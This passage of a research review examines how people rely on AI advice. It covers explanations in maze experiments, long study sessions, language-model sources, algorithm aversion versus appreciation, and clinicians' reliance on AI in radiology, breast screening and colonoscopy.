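| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI when the mazes were hard. They had also predicted a reduction for the medium mazes but didn't find a clear one. As they predicted, they found no clear difference for the easy mazes, but the interval is wide enough to include a reduction as large as the one for the hard mazes. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but weaker evidence that difficulty determines when they do.

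The evidence on the effort of checking is more convincing. In the second study, the explanation was a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. They overrelied more with the list than with the highlighted path on both medium and hard mazes, and about as much as people with no explanation. In an exploratory third study, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the AI's wrong answers. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result makes sense because they could see the mistake at a glance.

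The fourth study varied the reward. The 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved, and they overrelied less when they earned 50 cents. Explanations again reduced overreliance. By the formula, someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and would certainly find the exit by checking gains an average of 10 cents from checking at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The smaller gain probably wasn't enough to make some people check.

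In the fifth study, 76 people chose between earning a fixed number of credits with the AI's suggestion alone and earning fewer with an explanation as well. On medium mazes, they gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path than they did on easy mazes, and about 19 more than they did for the list of directions. They seem to have valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more effort.

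### What the account predicts elsewhere

Applying the account to an untested task requires estimates of how long the task takes a person without the AI, how long it takes to check the AI's answer with the explanation, and how much a right answer is worth. Suppose an AI searches a company's 4,000 payments for one that was made twice, and shows the two entries side by side. An accountant can check this in seconds, whereas the search would take days, so the explanation should reduce overreliance. Now suppose an AI predicts whether a tenant will pay the rent next year and lists the factors behind its prediction. The landlord can read the list quickly but can't use it to check whether the prediction is true, so the account gives no reason to expect the explanation to reduce overreliance.

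Many explanations don't help people check an AI's answer the way a highlighted path through a maze does. For example, highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but they don't prove that its answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only complete, accurate explanations in a low-stakes game, and that they don't know whether the results hold for partial explanations or for professionals in medicine or law.

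The formula also implies that people should accept a larger share of an AI's remaining mistakes as it gets more accurate, because *a* rises and checking becomes less worthwhile. These studies didn't test this. If the AI in the fourth study had been right 98% of the time, and participants had known this, checking for a 50-cent reward would have gained them only 1 cent on average.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations sometimes increased overreliance, which is a more serious problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging the reviews was too easy for explanations to save effort, and that the arguments for the law school questions were too hard to check. This could explain why explanations didn't help, but not why they increased overreliance. An explanation may also increase trust by making the AI seem more competent, which would raise *a* in the formula and make checking seem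 less necessary. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their experiments to keep differences in trust small, so we can learn little from their results about how strong this effect is elsewhere.

There is also a risk that researchers will decide how much effort each option takes after seeing the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest in one place that forcing functions work by making the task harder, and in another that they work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. Yet their first study found that people overrelied more when the task got harder. The account is testable only if researchers measure the effort of each option before they see how often people overrely. They could do this using choices like those in the fifth study, or by timing people.

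### Whether long experiments cause the problem

People may also become less willing to check AI advice as they get tired or bored. Many experiments ask participants to make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which few people outside a laboratory would do in one sitting. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked whether these long series cause some of the overreliance that researchers report.

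Zhang and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each subject's occupation from five options, with advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some people did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, using links sent to their phones. Within each group, some people saw highlighted words as explanations and some didn't. Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over the series.

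In the single session, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on. They may have been getting tired or careless, but they may equally have come to trust the AI more, which would happen at work too.

The short sessions should have separated these possible causes, but they didn't. Overreliance also rose in the short sessions with explanations, and fell slightly in those without. Neither the type of session nor the explanations made a significant difference to participants' overall rates of overreliance. With 47 people split between four conditions, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Participants also complained about having so many sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome as the long one. Zhang and colleagues call the work a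 first attempt and leave the question open.

Tracking overreliance block by block is still useful. If overreliance rises by 13 points over 50 decisions, its average will be higher in a study with 50 decisions than in one with 10, even if the people, the AI and the explanations are the same.

### Explanations and sources from language models

The language models behind chatbots usually give supporting details without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these details and links to sources affect reliance. Their 308 American participants each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Kim and colleagues had prepared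 these answers with real AI products. Each answer appeared either on its own or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

The first two columns of figures show how often participants agreed with Theta. The third is their average accuracy in the experiment, and the last is what their accuracy would be with a model that was right 90% of the time, if they behaved in the same way:

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Accuracy, model right 50% | Accuracy, model right 90% |
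|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they did in two of the three tasks that Bansal and colleagues used. The finding therefore holds for fluent paragraphs as well as highlighted words, and for language models as well as older classifiers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as explanations were meant to do. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy with a model that was right half the time, but explanations and sources together would do better with one that was right 90% of the time.

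The high agreement with wrong answers is partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. These figures probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary questions, though the differences between the four kinds of response might.

The cost-benefit account predicts the effect of sources fairly well. Participants weren't allowed to search the internet, so they could check an answer against outside information only by clicking the links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People weren't randomly assigned to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Most people didn't find clicking worth the effort, and 189 of the 308 never did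 it. They received a flat payment of $3.75, so a right answer earned them nothing extra. The account predicts that more people would click if they were paid for accuracy, which would be easy to test.

It also predicts that people will overrely less when a mistake is easy to see. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This difference fits the prediction, but 70% is far above the zero that Vasconcelos and colleagues observed when the path turned blue. Noticing and comparing two numbers takes more effort than seeing a blue line. Also, only three questions had contradictory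 explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77% even when participants also had sources. The account on its own doesn't predict such an increase. Participants rated answers with explanations as much better justified, even when the answers were wrong, so the explanations probably raised their estimate of Theta's accuracy. The account fits all of these results if trust is added to it, but it then makes a firm prediction about a new explanation only if someone has measured both how much trust the explanation adds and how much effort it saves.

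The benefit of sources also depends on their quality. The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might even increase overreliance, because participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and most never clicked on one.

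## Whether people distrust or prefer algorithmic advice

Psychologists have reported both that people distrust advice from algorithms and that people prefer it to advice from other people. They call the first finding algorithm aversion and the second algorithm appreciation. An algorithm here can be as simple as a formula that predicts a student's results from test scores. The two findings can't both be true as general statements, but the experiments compared different things, which explains most of the conflict.

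### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing its mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play a university admissions officer. They saw the application details of real business students and forecast each student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of information also made forecasts. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result.

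Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the correct answers. Others made their own forecasts and saw how accurate those were, or saw both sets of results. A control group saw neither. The model was more accurate than the participants, but its average error was still about 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for people, so anyone who saw its forecasts saw many mistakes.

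Dietvorst and colleagues predicted that seeing these mistakes would make people less willing to use the model, even if people's own mistakes were larger. This happened in all four experiments that varied what participants saw. The last column below shows how much smaller the share choosing the model was among people who had seen both forecasters than among people who had not seen the model perform. These figures are upper limits calculated from the published test statistics, but the true differences should be close to them unless nearly everyone made the same choice.

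| Forecast | Participants | Human rival | Extra error made by people | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' success | 361 | Self | 15% | up to 41 points |
| Airline passengers by US state | 410 | Self | 97% | up to 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 1,036 | Self | 90% | up to 16 points |
| Students' success | 354 | Another participant | 15% | up to 24 points |

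Dietvorst and colleagues ran the third experiment in the table as a direct replication of the second because they had seen weaker results in similar earlier studies. It confirmed the effect. The effect therefore had the same direction across two tasks and two kinds of rival forecaster, but its size varied. When people chose between the model and their own forecasts, the fall in reliance on the model was less than half as large for airline passengers as for the other task, though the model's advantage was much greater for airline passengers.

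Aversion in this sense means that people become less willing to use the model, though a majority may still choose it. In the large replication, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect forecasts than they would. Of these people, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### The same advice under two labels

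*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor design, in which participants make a numerical estimate, receive advice, and then estimate again. In most experiments everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels could be truthful because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers measured the weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

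| Task | Participants | Weight, algorithm | Weight, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing weight again, student sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The preference for the algorithm is fairly steady across these tasks, ranging from 0.10 to 0.16. Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment's materials to 119 researchers, who predicted on average that participants would give human advice 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants gave it 12 points less.

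People who prefer an algorithm to another person may still rely on it too little. In the experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the algorithm as based on the estimates of 314 people and the human adviser as one person picked at random from that group. They argue that anyone offered the combined estimate should have dropped their own guess and given the advice a weight of 1, but the average weight was 0.34.

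Professionals also showed a weaker preference for algorithmic advice. In another experiment, 301 online participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to people's advice, while 70 American national security specialists gave little weight to either. The specialists made less accurate forecasts than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm.

### How far the designs explain the conflict

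The most important difference is whether people saw the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues saw no record of its performance. Neither did the control groups in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups either preferred the model or were indifferent. The two sets of results are therefore roughly consistent under the same conditions. The control groups also contradict other researchers' claim that the 2015 paper proves people reject algorithms in general. Dietvorst and colleagues encouraged that reading, though, by concluding that people will be biased against algorithms wherever errors are likely, which they thought was true of virtually all forecasting.

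Visible mistakes can't fully explain why people distrust algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues mention an older experiment in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's, and another in which people still preferred an "expert system" after seeing it make mistakes.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose estimate it is compared with. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and its control condition, in which nobody sees any results before choosing. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm hardly differed between the two groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence. Still, most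 people in both groups chose the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues had likewise found that people turned away from a model they had seen err even when the alternative was a stranger's estimate.

The 66% also differs from the result in the earlier sample, which was about evenly split in the same condition, according to Logg and colleagues. The exact level therefore did not generalise from one sample to the other.

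Two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour if one measures reliance by a single choice and the other by how far people adjust an estimate. Suppose someone gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and another person's advice a weight of 0.30. They prefer the algorithm as an adviser but still stay closer to their own first guess than to its advice. If they had to choose between their own guess and the algorithm's, they might well pick their own, and a researcher would record aversion. The choice format doesn't reverse the result by itself, however, since 39 of 52 students in one of the appreciation experiments chose to hear from an algorithm rather than another participant. The format seems to have a larger effect once people know that the algorithm is imperfect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will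 use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

It is less clear how much people's reliance on algorithms depends on whether the task seems objective or subjective. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argued for "task-dependent algorithm aversion", and Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) summarise their finding as a general hesitancy to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Logg and colleagues tested predictions about songs and dating because they thought these were subjective, and still found algorithm appreciation. But their participants were predicting other people's tastes, and a song's chart position is a matter of fact. In older studies that Logg and colleagues cite, people choosing books, films or jokes for themselves relied more on friends than on recommender systems. People may be more willing to rely on algorithms when predicting someone else's taste than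 when choosing for themselves.

### What the meta-analyses add

By 2020, Burton, Stein and Jensen had published a systematic review of algorithm aversion. In a later meta-analysis of 163 studies, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personalisation, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. MIT Sloan reports that coders rated the decision in each study on both features. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, for example.

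Qin and colleagues measured preferences in Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples, with positive values favouring AI. The averages and 80% prediction intervals below exclude eight outliers. The last two columns give the expected share of new, comparable effects that favour AI, assuming true effects follow a bell curve. The first of these columns excludes the outliers, and the second uses all the data but splits each feature at its median.

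| AI seems | Personalisation | Average d | 80% prediction interval | Favour AI | Favour AI, median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Not needed | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 | 81% | 72% |
| More capable | Needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 | 1% | 18% |
| Less capable | Needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 | 18% | 25% |
| Less capable | Not needed | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 | 17% | 22% |

These two features predict the direction of a new result much better than a general claim of aversion or appreciation, but they leave a lot of variation unexplained. Even in the first row, I² is 91%, and between a fifth and just over a quarter of new effects should go in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The near certainty in the second row is based on only 14 samples and disappears with the median split.

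Qin and colleagues also described tasks by how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involve, which is close to the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. No combination that used either description significantly predicted appreciation. Tasks rated as analytical and unemotional had an average d of −0.17, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people welcome algorithms for all such tasks.

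Two other meta-analyses found mild aversion overall. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a small reluctance to accept AI across 287 effects. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average d of −0.21 across 440 effects from 76,142 people. Such an average depends as much on which tasks researchers chose as on the public's attitudes. In the table above, 46 of the 148 samples are in the first row, and the simple average over all 148 is about −0.20. If 60% of the samples had come from the first row, the average would have been zero, even with the same attitudes.

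These averages are also a poor guide to reliance. Li and colleagues counted favourable beliefs and feelings about AI as acceptance, along with decisions to use it. Zehnle and colleagues report in *Not all AI is created equal* that effects get smaller as experiments become more realistic. They suggest that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, which seems reasonable because so much depends on what the AI is compared with and how the choice is presented.

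### Other countries and later years

Evidence on differences between countries is much thinner. Qin and colleagues coded each country's unemployment, income per head, education and internet use, and Li and colleagues coded region. Comparing studies this way can easily mislead. If researchers in one country mostly study medical AI and those in another mostly study sales forecasts, the first country will look more averse to algorithms even if the two populations are identical. A fair test would give people in several countries the same task, the same advice and the same alternative to the algorithm. The experiments that established aversion and appreciation did not do this, since both teams recruited mainly through American universities and Mechanical Turk.

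Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Li and colleagues say the reluctance to accept AI is decreasing, and Zehnle and colleagues call it rapidly evolving. People may well be getting used to AI, but the systems and tasks studied have also changed. Only repeating the same experiment could separate these causes.

The data also provide little evidence about today's chatbots. All the articles that Qin and colleagues included date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm is, the most common kind of answer was a calculation or an equation. Someone who now reads that advice comes from "AI" may instead picture a system that converses fluently. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses vary with the label on the system, so we can't assume that appreciation of "an algorithm" extends to a language model.

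### The narrower claim that survives

Before seeing how an algorithm performs, lay people tend to give its numerical estimates more weight than those of other lay people, and seeing it make mistakes reduces their willingness to use it. This claim fits the experiments of both Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues. Dietvorst and colleagues predicted the effect of seeing mistakes and then replicated it. Logg and colleagues registered most of their experiments in advance, including the one that reused Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task. Researchers combined the two results into one account afterwards, but the control groups in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had already supported it by showing no general aversion to algorithms. The claim is well supported for American adults making forecasts with simple statistical models.

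The account based on capability and personalisation covers far more tasks, but it is less clearly a prediction. Qin and colleagues proposed it to reconcile conflicting findings, and the data they tested it on include the papers that conflicted. One part of it, that people tend to prefer AI where they think it does a better job, is also close to a truism. The other part is that people who want individual treatment should reject an AI even if they consider it more capable. This is more informative, but the evidence for it depends more on how the tasks are divided.

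In a proper test, coders would rate tasks that nobody has studied, and researchers would publish the predictions before running the experiments. If 20 of those tasks seemed to suit AI on both counts, existing estimates imply that people would still prefer a human for about four to six of them.

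## From online participants to clinicians at work

The experiments described so far mostly used paid online participants, who had no special skill at the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. Researchers have moved furthest from this setup in medicine, where they have given wrong advice to radiologists and tested AI on patients in working clinics. Doctors also follow wrong advice, but it is much less certain how often they would do so at work.

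### How realistic the experiments are

In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review the tasks in recent experiments on reliance and argue that researchers have largely neglected to make the decisions realistic. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, by two of the same authors, covers 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. The participants were laypeople or crowdworkers in 20 of these studies, the AI was simulated in 7, and the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise in about 45%.

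In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to human-AI synergy. All the experiments took place in artificial settings, so the result suggests at most that experts behave like other people in an experiment, and can't show that they behave the same way at work.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought came from an AI system but the researchers had prepared. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press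 release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice and still got only 45.5% of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. That figure is imprecise because the group had only five people. The published standard deviation implies a 95% confidence interval from about 34% to 57%.

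Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but wrong suggestions may not account for the whole gap. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. If they would have rated 60% correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right suggestions raised it by 20.

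An experiment with an unaided condition shows how much this baseline matters. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays online, choosing from 14 options. Some X-rays came with a real AI model's diagnosis, shown alone, with a map of the areas that had influenced it, or with example images of the same condition. Others came with no AI diagnosis. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on two thirds of them.

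| What physicians saw | Correct on images the AI got right | Correct on images the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% |

Physicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis scored 37 points lower when it was wrong than when it was right. Physicians without AI also scored 21 points lower on the images the AI got wrong, probably because images that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people. The rest of the gap reflects the AI's help on the images it got right. Wrong diagnoses did no measurable harm, but the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect, because the figures in the last column have confidence intervals from roughly 10% to 40%. Solomon and colleagues suggest that difficulty may explain the low scores, but they also conclude that physicians trust AI too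 much, which these figures don't support.

Simulated errors may therefore exaggerate the harm. If experimenters place wrong advice on images that doctors would otherwise read correctly, it can lower accuracy more than a real AI's errors would, because a real AI may err on images that doctors would misread anyway.

Two small studies did compare assisted readings with unaided ones and found harm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only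 30 readings.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the other study, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The readers apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that no cancer was there.

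These results resemble those from online participants. In the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with pictures of meals, an immediate wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 41 points. So the finding that wrong advice can make people less accurate than they would be alone generalises to at least some medical professionals. The drops in accuracy are also similar, at roughly 30 to 40 points, but this is probably a coincidence, because they depend on how easy the errors were to spot.

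Doctors may be reacting to advice in general and not to AI in particular. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Doctors given right advice

In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, physicians who saw a correct AI diagnosis still gave a different answer 36% of the time, which is substantial underreliance by the definitions used here. The same experiment found no measurable harm from wrong advice.

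In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays could see an AI's predictions and whether they could see the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent when they weren't.

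The second mistake is to treat the AI's output as independent evidence when it is not, which makes a radiologist too confident whenever the AI agrees. Suppose a radiologist starts out thinking a collapsed lung is as likely as not, then sees a shadow that makes it three times as likely as the alternative. The AI's output also favours a collapsed lung by three to one. If the two judgements rest on independent evidence, the odds are nine to one, a probability of 90%. If the AI is only responding to the same shadow, its output adds nothing and the probability is still 75%.

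Underweighting and double counting can partly cancel out, so a radiologist who makes both mistakes may still reach a sensible probability. Agarwal and colleagues still concluded that, unless radiologists stopped making these mistakes, giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI would usually be better than having a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

### Whether experience predicts who benefits

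The mammogram and aneurysm experiments both suggest that experienced doctors are less susceptible to wrong advice. However, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI helped a radiologist reading chest X-rays. Radiologists who performed worse without AI did not consistently gain more from it either. The study therefore does not support the idea that hospitals should give AI to their most experienced staff, or that beginners have the most to gain from it. The AI's own errors strongly influenced the results.

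These findings are compatible, because experienced doctors may lose less from wrong advice but also gain less from right advice. Suppose that right advice raises a beginner's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, while a specialist gains 4 points from right advice and loses nothing from wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the beginner gains 5 points on average and the specialist 3.6. If it is right 80% of the time, the beginner gains nothing and the specialist 3.2. Who benefits more would then depend on the AI's accuracy, and a study that pooled diagnoses on which that accuracy varied could find no consistent effect of experience.

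Knowing about AI may not protect doctors either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors inserted in three of six cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received the unmodified suggestions. The trial didn't include untrained physicians, so we can't tell from it whether the course reduced the harm.

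### Randomised trials in breast screening

The largest completed trial of AI in cancer screening is MASAI, which ran within Sweden's national breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the higher-risk ones. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

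The table includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
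| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met this standard. The 12% reduction, which The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* presented as a benefit, could be due to chance. The increase in cancers found at screening is much clearer.

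MASAI is strong evidence that AI can improve a screening programme, but it is only indirect evidence about reliance. The published outcomes don't show how often radiologists dismissed a correct mark, accepted a wrong one or overlooked a cancer that the AI hadn't marked. The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show synergy. Some of the gain may come from reserving second readings for the cases where they are most useful, which doesn't require anyone to judge advice well. Allocating readings this way is closer to the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues favoured than to the setup of the usual laboratory experiment.

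*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues more broadly that measures of reliance only suit clinical AI that predicts exactly what the clinician has to decide. Many medical systems instead retrieve information or forecast possible outcomes. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 30% risk of deteriorating overnight, for example, has no recommendation to accept or reject. A rate of overreliance has no obvious meaning for such a system, so researchers have to judge the system by what happens to patients.

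The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Their experience matters if inexperienced readers are easier to mislead. A larger trial has begun in England, where the health service plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

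### Working without AI after getting used to it

Even if AI improves doctors' work while they use it, it may make them worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In two randomised trials described by Sánchez, AI that marks possible growths on the screen raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

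Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without the AI. As Sánchez recounts, they used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine practice, and compared 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them were all experienced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

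One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used it, so the detection rate may have fallen because the patients differed between the two periods, or for seasonal or other reasons. The researchers still found lower detection after AI was introduced when they adjusted for such differences, but they could adjust only for those they had measured. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

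This study may show an effect of past reliance that ordinary experiments can't detect, because they end after an hour or so and rarely test people again without the AI. It doesn't measure overreliance as defined here, since the doctors received no advice in the examinations it counted.

If the drop is real, whether a hospital gains overall depends on how often its doctors use AI. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 9 percentage points when doctors use it, but having used it lowers their rate by 6 points when they work without it. The hospital would then find adenomas in more patients overall only if it used AI in more than 40% of examinations. The 40% is only illustrative because the two effects come from different hospitals, but the example shows why a trial that counts only assisted examinations could overstate the benefit.

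### Why laboratory rates don't carry over to the clinic

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Test sets also contain far more disease than real screening. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) were partly studying the effect of prevalence in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, and half of their mammograms came from women with cancer. In the AI group of MASAI, by contrast, there were about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting both interval cancers and those found at screening.

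A trial could therefore show a clear overall gain despite a lot of overreliance. Suppose that the AI fails to mark 10% of cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, and that radiologists' chance of finding these falls from 71% to 39%, as in the NHS study. They would miss about 0.26 more of these cancers per 1,000 women than without AI. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, so a loss of this size could easily go unnoticed.

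The NHS figure may not apply to ordinary screening. With only one missed cancer in every 1,250 mammograms, radiologists may be less watchful at work than in the laboratory. They also have good reason to expect any given woman to be healthy, so a mammogram without a mark may seem even less worth a second look. Both would make the drop in sensitivity larger at work. On the other hand, the cancers that a good AI misses in practice may be so hard to see that radiologists would rarely find them anyway, which would make the drop smaller.

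Accountability could also make doctors' reliance on AI either more or less appropriate. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), crowdworkers looking for fake reviews used AI advice more appropriately when they stood to lose more money. Dratsch suggests in the RSNA press release that doctors who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to follow wrong advice. But Sánchez points out that a doctor may face a legal claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. A doctor who fears the second kind of claim more would agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

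Clinicians usually have less time than participants in an experiment. According to the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people check advice only if it seems worth the effort, and checking takes time that a clinician's other patients need. If a hospital used the MASAI trial's software to make each radiologist read more mammograms per hour, its radiologists might over-rely on the software more than those in the trial did.

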